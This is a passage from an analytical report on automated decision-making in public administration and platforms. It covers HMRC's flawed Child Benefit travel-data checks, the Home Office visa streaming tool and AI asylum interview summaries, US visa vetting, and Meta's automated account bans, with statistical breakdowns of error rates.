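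HMRC knew that the travel data had gaps, but the pilot did not reveal the problem in Northern Ireland. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that the pilot had probably covered only 140 cases there, which may have been too few (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). That explanation seems weak, because if 90% of those claimants were also eligible, HMRC would have cleared about 126 of them, compared with about 65 at the pilot's average rate. A simple breakdown by region would have shown the difference.

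### What changed after the pilot

HMRC had planned to use experienced staff for the rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary workers. The PAYE check requires judgment because, for example, a payment might be a pension rather than a wage, or the employer might operate in several countries. HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. When Marks first explained the decision to MPs, he said HMRC had left the check out "in order to streamline the process", according to Dunton (2025), in *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*.

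The flight data also went back five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. About the same share of claimants matched as in the pilot, so the number of flags did not reveal the change.

Proving eligibility also became harder. The pilot's form had five pages and 14 questions, but in the rollout, claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) received one with 14 pages and 73 questions. HMRC wanted more information about people who might still qualify under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but it sent the longer form to everyone who had travelled to those countries, whatever their nationality. It had not tested this form, and believes most claimants in the rollout received it.

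HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and more than 21,000 in the next six. It did not start deciding cases until October, so it began expanding the checks in mid-September without knowing how the first cases had turned out. Calls from claimants rose sharply, but total complaints about Child Benefit did not. HMRC recognised around mid-October that it needed to act, yet it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month.

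### Why a smaller share of flags was correct

The National Audit Office compared the outcomes of the two stages as they stood in April 2026:

| Outcome | Pilot | Share | Rollout | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 | 13% | 5,327 | 22% |
| Cleared on other evidence | 1,411 | 34% | 8,829 | 37% |
| Ineligible | 2,245 | 54% | 9,010 | 38% |
| Undecided | 0 | 0% | 628 | 3% |
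| All matches investigated | 4,183 | 100% | 23,794 | 100% |

HMRC reported that 61% of the pilot's enquiries found an ineligible claimant. It opened those enquiries only after the PAYE check had removed 527 people, about 12% of the matches the Home Office returned. Including those 527 people lowers the share to 54% of the matches investigated, which is the positive predictive value of the flight match after the minor exclusions. The comparable figure for the rollout is 38%.

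Both figures include people whom the PAYE check cleared, whether before or after their payments stopped. Moving the check therefore cannot by itself explain the fall of 16 percentage points.

HMRC attributes the fall to a concession in October that let claimants confirm by telephone, without sending documents, that they lived in the UK. It also told the auditors that the PAYE check it eventually ran was less rigorous than the pilot's and tended to favour the claimant. In the table, about ten of the 16 points correspond to extra clearances by the PAYE check, three to extra clearances on other evidence and three to undecided cases. This suggests the looser PAYE check mattered at least as much as the telephone calls. The division is rough, though, because someone cleared by PAYE had no need to call, and the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson said in *Child Benefit* (2026) that HMRC could not completely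 separate the two groups.

The PAYE check cannot explain the whole difference. Even if all the extra people it cleared and all the undecided claimants were ineligible, the share of ineligible claimants in the rollout would be only about 50%.

The longer look-back may have contributed. A five-year period allows more chances for a cancelled trip or an unrecorded return, and a claimant who had spent four months abroad in 2021 might have lived in Britain ever since. However, many more false flags should have raised the share of claimants who matched, and HMRC said that share was steady. Comparing the outcomes for old and recent flights would help to show whether the longer look-back mattered.

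The share of Northern Irish claimants does not explain the change, because it was about 3% in both stages. Nor does the longer form, which probably had the opposite effect, since HMRC treated people who failed to return it as ineligible.

The pilot's result may also have been too high. HMRC told MPs in November 2025 that nearly three-quarters of the pilot's enquiries had found non-compliance, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). Dunton put the number of people removed at 2,600, which is 71% of the enquiries. HMRC later overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. That would leave about 2,240 people, almost exactly the auditors' figure, so the 61% appears to be the share that remained after successful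 appeals.

Eligible people who never challenged the decision would still be counted as ineligible. If there were many of them, the telephone calls in 2025 partly corrected a fault in the pilot; otherwise, the calls mainly let ineligible people keep their benefit. HMRC could find out which was the case by investigating a random sample of the claimants it cleared and those it cut off, more thoroughly than it did the first time.

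### How much the early check would have prevented

Moving the PAYE check increased the number of eligible families who lost their payments. When HMRC later ran the check, it cleared 5,327 claimants whose benefit had already stopped. The stricter version used in the pilot would have cleared about 3,000 at the pilot's rate. HMRC wrongly suspended about 14,400 claimants, so running the check before stopping payments would have spared between a fifth and just over a third of them.

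Most of the others would have had their payments suspended anyway. PAYE records show no wages for people who are self-employed or out of work, and HMRC's practice was to suspend payments first and ask for evidence afterwards. It had done the same in the pilot, where 39% of the people whose payments it suspended turned out to be eligible. HMRC still considered the pilot a success, partly because its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error only half the time.

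Suspending payments immediately saved relatively little. One month of Child Benefit for the roughly 9,300 ineligible claimants in the rollout comes to about £1.5 million at the average rate, compared with the £60 million that HMRC says the rollout saved. An internal HMRC report obtained by The Detail also justified the suspensions on the grounds that losing the money would prompt people to get in touch. This argument has some merit, because silence from a family whose payments have just stopped is better evidence that they have left than silence from the former claimants in Michigan, who no longer received any benefit. But HMRC could have obtained the same evidence by writing to families first and suspending payments only to those who did not answer.

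### Why the published figures disagree

Estimates of how many families HMRC wrongly targeted changed repeatedly over nine months:

| Date of count | Published figure | What affects it |
|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 15% reinstated | Most cases were undecided |
| End of December 2025 | 71% eligible, 5% ineligible | Recording errors, and many cases undecided |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 eligible, 9,600 ineligible | Recording errors corrected |
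| April 2026 | 59% eligible, 38% ineligible | 3% undecided |
| April 2026 | "Over 8000" eligible | Omits people cleared by the PAYE check |
| July 2026 | 14,400 eligible, 9,300 ineligible | Nearly all cases closed |

The 71% figure that Marks gave MPs in January was wrong because it included cases that HMRC staff had assessed but never opened as enquiries, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The corrected figures show that HMRC had cleared about 12,800 people by the end of December, or 54% of those whose payments it had suspended. The figure of over 8,000 in a National Audit Office press release undercounts wrongful suspensions because it leaves out the 5,327 people cleared through PAYE, who had also lost their payments.

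Timing had an even larger effect on the share of claimants found ineligible. HMRC had found only 8% ineligible among the cases closed by the end of December, but 41% among those closed by the end of February. Eligible families had an urgent reason to respond, so HMRC could clear them quickly. It usually had to wait out a claimant's failure to reply before concluding that they had left the UK. The share reported in January, about 4% or 5% of suspended claimants, was therefore bound to be too low.

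HMRC had made 9,600 findings of ineligibility by the end of February, about 8,600 of them since the start of January. Marks had told MPs in January that the people in the remaining open cases had not responded to letters or calls, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Many of the findings from those two months were therefore probably based on a lack of response, and some may be wrong. Reconsiderations had already reduced the total to 9,300 by July.

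### No single owner

HMRC's internal auditors found in December 2025 that the exercise had no senior responsible owner, the official who answers for a government project as a whole. No committee was responsible for approving its expansion. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff had decided to move the PAYE check and lengthen the form. HMRC said they had felt empowered to do so. Nobody formally assessed what would happen to eligible claimants, and nobody consulted HMRC's customer service specialists about the letters.

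A cross-government board had reviewed the pilot, but its remit was data sharing between the Home Office and HMRC. HMRC presented the pilot's results to the board in April 2025, a month before the workshop, and received final approval in July. HMRC did not tell the board that it planned to change the process that had produced those results. It regarded the changes as internal and as coming after the data had been shared, and the rules did not require it to report them. The board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes of this kind.

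HMRC still took this narrow view of the data sharing after the rollout failed. In mid-November, after apologising to claimants, it told the Cabinet Office in an internal report that the exchange of data "continues to work as expected and agreed". It still predicted that about 64% of cases would prove ineligible. The Home Office had warned HMRC from the start that travel data could not establish where someone lived, so it could fairly say that it had supplied what it promised. HMRC was responsible for acting on the data, but no one person there was in charge.

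HMRC also lacked a measure that would have clearly shown the harm. Managers tracked eligible and ineligible claims and the losses prevented, but had no targets for claimants' experience and could not calculate how long families waited to get their money back. An equality assessment before the rollout had predicted only a small administrative burden for eligible claimants. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63.

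### The redesign and the savings

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 under new oversight. Claimants now have at least a month to respond before HMRC suspends payments, and those who do not reply have another month before it decides. It restored the early PAYE check, added ferry and rail journeys to the data, and excluded Northern Irish claimants who had left the UK through Ireland. It also excludes cases in which the child was born after the absence. HMRC shortened the form and now asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four.

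The new process began with only 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case. By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in nearly half of the closed cases. Marks contrasted this with 39% in the first rollout, but that figure includes people cleared by the PAYE check, who are now removed before an enquiry is opened. Without them, the first rollout's share would be about 50%, so there is no evidence of an improvement yet. The new process's share may still rise as HMRC closes the cases of people who never reply.

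Parliament has continued to examine the exercise. In November 2025, Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, called HMRC "cavalier" with people's finances. In *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), the Public Accounts Committee invited evidence on how government should manage the risks of new methods for tackling fraud. *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, called the approach promising but the first rollout "poorly managed".

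HMRC estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million, which is more than £6,000 for each ineligible claimant, or more than three years of benefit for an average family. The estimate presumably includes payments that HMRC would otherwise have made in later years, so it depends on how long those claims would have gone undetected. HMRC had originally expected to save £128 million in the first year by finding 20,475 ineligible claimants. It had also forecast a return of about £14 for every £1 spent over five years, not counting the cost of repairing the rollout.

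Marks told MPs in September 2026 that total savings would be lower than the £350 million forecast in 2024. To limit the shortfall, HMRC is considering searching for absences over a longer period, with safeguards against investigating people who had returned before they claimed. Unless HMRC can also identify unused bookings and unrecorded returns, a longer search will bring in more of the old, faulty records that led it to suspend payments to eligible families in 2025.

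## Visa vetting and asylum decisions in Britain and the United States

HMRC's flight match selected families for investigation but gave caseworkers no guidance on how to judge their replies. An early stage can also influence the reviewer's judgment, by rating the case or by rewriting the evidence. A rating leads the reviewer to expect a good or bad applicant before reading the file, while rewriting means the reviewer reads a shorter version of what the applicant supplied. The Home Office has done both. From 2015 to August 2020, its "streaming tool" rated visa applications green, amber or red. Since April 2026, all its asylum caseworkers have had AI summaries of the interviews in which people explain why they need protection.

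### Green, amber and red

The streaming tool was a fairly simple database. In *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, David Bolt (2020), then the chief inspector of borders, lists the inputs to the tool's scores: the applicant's nationality, age, occupation, sponsor, travel history and reason for travel, and a year's records of immigration offences by similar people. A clerk entered the applicant's details, the tool produced a colour, and an entry clearance officer decided whether to issue the visa.

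Ministers kept a list of nationalities that staff could give extra scrutiny under an exception in equality law. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that applicants of a listed nationality automatically received a red rating, and that nationality could also count against other applicants. In 2020 the Home Office said the list was one of several criteria that the tool combined. It would not publish the method, so outsiders could not check how much nationality mattered. It argued that applicants could use the method to manipulate the system and that publishing the list could damage relations with other countries.

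The colour affected how long an officer spent on an application and which decisions a manager reviewed. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017) gives figures for visit visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017:

| Rating | Applications | Daily target per officer | Time per case | Refused | Decisions singled out for review |
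|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 75 | about 6 minutes | 3.6% | Refusals |
| Amber | 3,662 | 35 | about 13 minutes | 18.9% | Neither |
| Red | 6,421 | 25 | about 18 minutes | 51.4% | Approvals |

The times assume a working day of 7.4 hours. Some officers worked much faster. Those in Istanbul averaged 137 decisions a day at one point in late 2016, or just over three minutes per decision across all colours.

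Officers could usually close a case alone if they agreed with the colour, but had to satisfy a manager if they disagreed. This arrangement, which Michigan's consultants had also proposed for fraud findings, gives staff a practical reason to agree. It also used up the managers' time. Croydon's officers went against the colour more than 3,600 times in those two months, or about 18 cases per working day for each of the five managers. The inspectors doubted that the managers had any time left to review green applications that officers had approved, although these were most of the applications.

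### Whether the officers really decided

The inspectors warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool" because officers might look for evidence that supported the colour and give too little weight to evidence against it, especially when they had only a few minutes. The Home Office rejected this, replying that officers had to assess every application against the immigration rules whatever its colour, and that in April 2017 managers had begun daily random checks, which included green approvals. Caroline Nokes (2019), then the immigration minister, told MPs in *2019 Speech on Visa Processing* that the tool was "used only to allocate applications, not to decide them".

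The Home Office had a good case on red applications. Officers approved nearly half of them, and Bolt watched one officer grant two linked red applications after examining the evidence of income and employment. Croydon's officers also approved 72% of red applications for settlement visas, which are for people moving to Britain permanently, but only 62.5% of amber ones. If they had simply followed the colours, they would have approved a higher share of the amber applications. They had about 37 minutes for each settlement case and may have relied less on the tool because they had time to read the file.

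The defence is weaker for green applications. Managers told Bolt in 2019 that officers approved 99.5% of green applications from African visitors and 55% of red ones. He was confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically, but found it "less clear" that they considered every green one on its merits. Officers reviewing green applications are looking quickly for the very few that should be refused, and anyone is unlikely to notice if they miss one.

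Both sides have misquoted the approval rates. Nokes said the 2017 inspection showed that officers issued visas for "over 51%" of applications that needed further scrutiny, but 51.4% was the refusal rate for red-rated visit visa applications. UK Human Rights Blog compares approval rates of 99.5% for green applications and 48.6% for red ones, but the first is a 2019 figure for African visitors and the second is a 2017 figure for everyone who applied through Croydon.

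None of these rates shows how much the colour changed decisions. Officers would refuse far more red applications than green ones if the tool were good at spotting weak applications and they ignored it, or if the tool were poor and they trusted it. The Home Office could have separated these explanations by giving officers the same files with different colours. Croydon once came close to running this test by accident, when someone temporarily deleted a question from the tool and some applications that would normally have been green came out amber. If officers refused these applications more often than similar ones rated green, the amber rating and the extra checks that came with it must have made the difference.

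The Home Office also could not easily learn which refusals were mistakes. It can find out whether a visitor it admitted overstayed, but not whether someone it refused would have gone home on time. The records that fed the tool could therefore show its misses but hardly any of its false alarms, which is the reverse of the usual verification bias.

### How past refusals fed later ratings

A nationality could join the ministers' list because its members had often overstayed or worked illegally, or because officers had often refused them visas. UK Human Rights Blog reports that refusals also counted as "adverse events". An earlier version of the UK rules, apparently from 2011, set a numerical test. In at least one of the previous three months, refusals, other adverse decisions and breaches of immigration law had to exceed both 150 in total and 50 for every 1,000 people admitted. Ministers replaced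 those rules in 2015, but the old test shows how such a list can sustain itself, because refusing people of a listed nationality could help keep that nationality on the list.

Suppose 5,000 people of one nationality apply each month, nobody breaks any rules, and officers refuse 4% of them. That makes 200 refusals and 4,800 admissions, or 42 refusals per 1,000 admissions, which is too few to put the nationality on the list. Now suppose the nationality joins the list after one unusual month, and closer scrutiny raises the refusal rate to 6%. Officers then refuse 300 people and admit 4,700, or 64 refusals per 1,000 admissions, which is enough to keep the nationality on the list. The applicants are the same in both cases, so whether their nationality is on the list depends on whether it was on the list before.

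The extra refusals might be correct, because an officer with more time may notice a forged bank statement that a hurried colleague would miss. The comparison between nationalities would still be unfair, because similar forgeries from unlisted countries would more often go unnoticed. A fairer list would use a random sample of applications from every country, examined equally closely.

Nokes called the tool an automated flowchart and stressed that it involved no machine learning. It could still produce feedback, which requires only a count of past decisions and a rule that uses it. Some of the effect may be missing from that count, because people who never apply are not among the refusals. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* reports that academic and non-profit organisations had stopped trying to bring colleagues from certain countries to Britain.

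### The lawsuit and the tool's successors

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court in 2020 with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), the charity argued that using nationality in this way was unlawful race discrimination, that the feedback from refusals made the tool irrational, and that the ratings encouraged officers to look for confirmation. The charity was therefore mainly worried about wrongful refusals, whereas the inspectors had been more concerned about green applications that officers approved too easily.

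No court decided whether the tool was discriminatory. The Home Office denied that it was, but agreed to stop using it from 7 August 2020 while it redesigned the process.

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023) describes the four questions used in the replacement. They were whether the applicant had recently travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in Europe; whether the trip would cost them no more than a tenth of their annual income; whether they or their sponsor had been in work for two years; and whether they planned to stay for less than a month. Applications with at least three favourable answers went to junior staff and the rest to more senior officers. None of the questions mentioned nationality, but income and past travel differ a great deal between countries.

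The Home Office brought back the nationality list in October 2021 and introduced a partly automated database a month later. Inspectors who sampled 100 applications found that officers were generally deciding them on their merits, but that managers did too little to check whether the routing worked. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution* (2025) describes a version of the system extended to visas for refugees' families.

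A newer rule, the "visa brake", applies by nationality and doesn't rate individual applicants. Since March 2026, it has stopped student visas for people from Afghanistan, Cameroon, Myanmar and Sudan. In *Sadat Farah v SSHD* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), a case brought by seven affected students, the government estimated that the rule would prevent about 4,300 visas and 1,300 asylum claims over 18 months. On those figures, about 70% of the people it excludes would have come to study and never claimed asylum. Some of the other 30% would presumably have qualified for protection, so claiming asylum would not necessarily have been an abuse of the system.

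### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office's summary tool condenses transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. A separate policy search tool finds and summarises official information about conditions in the applicant's country. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that both tools use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. All asylum decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026.

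The argument for the tools is that they save time without harming decisions. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in two offices, in which caseworkers logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Caseworkers spent 23 minutes less on each transcript when they had summaries, a 32% saving that implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. In the search tool's pilot, caseworkers saved 37 minutes per case. In *Asylum*, Alex Norris (2026), the minister responsible, was still citing the 23 minutes to MPs a few days before the national rollout.

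The evaluation found no effect on quality. Reviewers who examined a sample of decisions upheld a similar share in both groups and did not attribute any of the faults to the summaries. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. The Home Office says the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process", since the caseworker still has the transcript and makes the decision.

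But in the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before caseworkers saw them. The finding about quality therefore applies to a pipeline with this expert check, which the national rollout did not keep for every case. HMRC similarly dropped the early search of tax records when it ran its Child Benefit checks on a larger scale. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions that reviewers sampled, so it is also unclear how large an effect they could have missed.

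Caseworkers had mixed views of the summaries. Of the 26 who answered the survey, 77% said a summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The evaluation reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the same survey. It recommends fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout and closely monitoring accuracy afterwards.

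### What the later checks found

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% of them, about 45, failed an initial assessment. The specialists examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30. Open Rights Group gives failure rates of 22% and 15% for the two stages, apparently because it divided the 30 by all 203 summaries instead of by the 56.

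It is unclear how the specialists chose the 56 summaries, so the total number of failures is uncertain. The 56 cannot all have failed the initial assessment, because only about 45 summaries did. The specialists may have re-examined every doubtful summary, in which case 30 is the final number of failures. At the other extreme, they may have checked summaries that had passed, in which case the 30 are in addition to the earlier 45 or so.

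| How to count | Failures | Share of 203 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial assessment only | 45 | 22% | 17% to 28% |
| Second stage was the final verdict | 30 | 15% | 11% to 20% |
| Second-stage failures were all additional | 75 | 37% | 31% to 44% |

The confidence intervals are valid only if the specialists picked the 203 at random. Open Rights Group calls the exercise "dip sampling", which could mean a random selection or whatever files were convenient.

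All three shares are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the comparison is rough because the evaluation does not give the number of summaries behind that figure. If the 334 logged cases all used summaries that had passed, the specialists would have started with about 367 and removed about 33. The specialists may also have used a different standard in 2026, and the published accounts do not define a failure. A wrong date and a missing account of torture could both have counted as failures, though their consequences for the applicant would be very different.

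Open Rights Group estimates that caseworkers handled about 70,000 cases in those four months, so the specialists checked about 0.3% of the summaries. This small share matters little for measuring the error rate if the sample was random, because 203 summaries give almost the same precision whether they come from 7,000 or 70,000. But it makes the checks a weak safeguard, because they cannot correct errors in the other 99.7%. If 22% is representative, about 15,000 summaries that would have failed the initial assessment reached caseworkers.

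A tool that gets nearly every fact right can still produce many summaries with errors. Suppose an interview contains 20 facts that matter, and the tool has a 1.2% chance of losing or distorting each one, independently of the others. About 21% of its summaries will then contain at least one error.

### What a summary leaves out

The streaming tool, which filtered cases, could lead an officer to skim a file, but the file remained complete, and a suspicious manager could reopen it and find what the officer had missed. A summary filters the evidence within a case, so a caseworker who reads only the summary has no sign of the facts it left out.

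An omission can be harder to notice than a false statement because the remaining account may still be coherent, giving the reader nothing to question. Suppose a woman tells her interviewer that police detained her twice, but the summary mentions only one detention. If her written statement mentions two, the caseworker may conclude that she has changed her story and doubt the rest of it, even though the software created the inconsistency. The caseworker's decision letter could then repeat the mistake in fluent prose, where it would be harder to spot, as happened with the wrong figures that Singh and Pawar planted in company reports.

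The pilot version of the tool did not show where in the transcript each statement in its summary came from. Its designers left out these references to keep the system simple, and some caseworkers said this limited the time they saved. References would help caseworkers verify what the summary includes, but would do little to reveal omissions, because somebody would still have to read the transcript to find missing facts.

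The Home Office intends the summary partly as a reminder for caseworkers returning to a case. This use is safer because a caseworker who remembers the interview may notice if the summary omits a detention, which someone new to the case will not. The 23 minutes saved on the transcript are therefore hard to interpret, since caseworkers could be spending less time rereading a familiar transcript or less time reading one for the first time. Recording which caseworkers opened the transcript, and whether they had conducted the interview, would help show where the time was saved.

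The applicant is in the best position to spot an omission, but Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office still does not tell applicants when it uses the tool. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), an earlier Open Rights Group paper, also argues that a model trained mostly on English and Western text may misread accounts from people whose first language is not English. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality but was too small to test other groups properly.

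The policy search tool also rewrites evidence. In the pilot, caseworkers had to open the full country document before relying on the tool's answer. This rule is sensible, but it helps only if caseworkers follow it. A search can still miss a relevant document or passage, and the caseworker may never learn that it exists. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the Home Office has stopped testing the tool and has no ongoing quality checks for it.

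It is uncertain whether the two tools have made the asylum system faster. According to Open Rights Group, the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing, policy or the mix of cases may have caused these changes, so they do not show that the tools slowed decisions. Given these figures, though, minutes saved on a transcript are a poor measure of how quickly people receive decisions.

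British immigration work still uses ratings. Open Rights Group's *New report* lists a tool that marks possible sham marriages with a red or green light and another that prioritises immigration cases for officials.

### Visa vetting in the United States

The United States vets visa applicants using government records and what the applicants post online. Since 2019, the State Department has required most applicants to list the social media accounts they have used in the past five years. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also screens some applications before consular officers decide them.

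Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* that ICE cancelled a competition for a new contract and will move its visa vetting applications to Foundry, a Palantir platform that brings separate databases together. Problems with earlier screening and with transferring data remained unresolved in October 2026.

Combining databases could help an officer notice that a suspicious record belongs to someone else with the same name. It could also make errors more dependent on one another if one mistaken record sets off several warnings.

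If software reads an applicant's social media posts and shows an officer only the worrying ones, it determines which applicants look suspicious and removes context that might clear them. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless post in 1,000, and the errors are independent. Someone with 3,000 harmless posts then has a 95% chance of at least one false flag. The officer might see a joke about a bomb without the conversation around it. An asylum summary can harm an applicant differently, by leaving out a fact that supports the claim.

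An accuracy figure for single posts would therefore be a poor guide to how many applicants the software wrongly flags. Refusal rates for flagged and unflagged applicants would be more useful, but officers may refuse people because of the flag, which is the same weakness as in the streaming tool's figures. The State Department could measure the flag's influence by having officers judge a random sample of complete files without seeing the flags, then comparing those judgments with the original decisions.

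## Account bans and appeals on Meta's platforms

Software usually makes the final decision to close an account on Facebook or Instagram, whereas an immigration officer makes the final decision on a visa, even if software has influenced it. Meta, which owns both platforms, closed about 152 million accounts in the European Union in the first half of 2025, 96% of them automatically. These figures come from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and the accompanying Instagram report (Meta, 2025). The Digital Services Act is an EU law that makes large platforms publish such figures and gives users a right to appeal.

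Meta closed 109 million Facebook accounts in the EU in six months. Facebook has about 264 million active users there, according to Social Media Today, so most of the closed accounts were presumably fake. But some bans affect real people, who can suddenly lose their contacts, photographs and customers.

### From a post to a ban

Meta's software limits how quickly an account can post, which catches bots. It also compares new posts with material that Meta has already found to break its rules, and AI models assess posts that don't match any of that material. The AI can leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Software also sorts the reviewers' queue by each post's severity, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

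The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes two routes from a violation to a ban. The Board is an independent panel that Meta created to review its moderation decisions. Under the first route, Meta records a strike that expires after a year. Early strikes bring warnings and restrictions, and Meta closes the account if its strikes reach a threshold. Under the second, which the Board calls "one and done", Meta closes the account after a single grave violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material. The second route is an any-can-flag rule applied to everything a person posts, so one mistaken flag in years of posting can close the account.

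Instagram has almost no penalties between a warning and a ban. Meta can stop accounts that break its rules from broadcasting live, which many people never do, but it doesn't temporarily suspend them. Meta's pages also give different thresholds for a 30-day restriction, five strikes on one page and ten on another.

A banned user can appeal to Meta. The Oversight Board cannot hear users' appeals against bans. It considered its first ban in 2026, and only because Meta referred the case. Users in the EU can also take a ban to an independent dispute body, but its decisions do not bind Meta.

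### What people did before and after March 2026

Before 2026, people mostly handled the decisions that depend on context. In the first half of 2025, software made 81% of Meta's removals of ordinary Facebook posts in the EU. Its share was 99% for spam, but only 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. Many of the human reviewers worked for contractors such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

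Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take over much of this work during the next few years, as each system consistently outperformed existing methods.

| Stage | Before the plan | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software and users' reports | Newer AI and users' reports |
| Clear violations | Mostly software | Mostly software |
| Review queue | People, many of them contractors | AI for repetitive work and fast-changing abuse, people for complex cases |
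| Bans | Mostly software, with specialists for escalated cases | People keep a "key role" in the riskiest decisions |
| Appeals against bans | A mix that Meta's figures do not break down | People keep a "key role" |
| Outside review | People | People |

Meta's phrase "key role" could mean that people read every appeal, or that they design the AI and check a few of its decisions. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan as giving AI more power over both bans and appeals, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's wording unless Meta intended the second meaning. Constantin adds that Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. According to Social Media Today, Meta reported about 7,700 moderators for the EU in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report.

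### Reports of wrongful bans

Constantin summarises a July 2026 New York Times investigation. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion under its fraud rules. Hanson appealed, but a week later Meta rejected her appeal and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the Times intervened.

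More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Over 500 people contacted the BBC about bans in 2025, according to a report carried by MyJoyOnline, and Meta frequently reversed bans when the BBC raised individual cases. The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on its case, mostly from people who did not understand their bans or disputed the reason. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it.

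These complaints cannot show how common wrongful bans are, because the people who complain are not a random sample and some may have broken the rules. They are better evidence about appeals, because if Meta reverses a ban after a journalist calls, it probably failed to consider available evidence in the ordinary appeal.

Some wrongful bans would not count as mistakes in Meta's statistics. If a hacker posts illegal images from someone's account, software that removes the images has classified them correctly, but the ban punishes the victim. Some commenters also told the Board that Meta had closed their new accounts because banned users may not open another. Such a closure follows the rules but is unfair if the original ban was wrong.

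In the case before the Board, Meta was slow to ban an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the posts only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The first review removed a sexual insult but missed the threats, which a second review found. The Board upheld the ban but criticised Meta for leaving the journalist at risk and for giving banned users too little explanation and too weak an appeal.

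### A very accurate classifier and a rare crime

The one-and-done rule is most dangerous to innocent users when the violation is rare. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, and one in 10,000 posts child exploitation images. Every other user posts 200 harmless photos a year. A classifier catches 95% of the offenders and wrongly flags only one harmless photo in 100,000. If its errors are independent, the chance that an innocent user gets at least one false flag in a year is:

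1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%

| | Offenders | Innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9,500 | about 200,000 |
| Also confirmed by a reviewer | 9,025 | about 4,000 |

If every flag led to a ban, about 95% of the banned users would be innocent, even though the classifier correctly clears 99.999% of harmless photos. The last row adds a reviewer who confirms 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones. This check would spare about 196,000 innocent people from a ban but let 475 offenders keep their accounts. The reviewer's false-positive rate is 2,000 times the classifier's per-photo rate, but the check is still very valuable because the reviewer errs on different cases.

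The rates are invented, and Meta's real errors are probably less frequent, since matching a photo against known illegal images should produce very few false alarms. Errors also cluster on particular accounts. For example, a parent who posts many beach photos may get several false flags while other users get none.

In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 377,837 Facebook posts in the EU under its rules on child exploitation, abuse and nudity, 77% of them automatically. It restored 25,689 posts after complaints, or about 7% of the number removed. If 95% of the removals had been mistakes, nearly all the affected users would have had to give up or lose their appeals. This is only a rough check, because the category includes innocent family photos that break a nudity rule, and the figures count posts instead of bans. Meta also reports suspected child exploitation to an American clearing house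 that works with the police, so the consequences of a false flag can go beyond losing an account.

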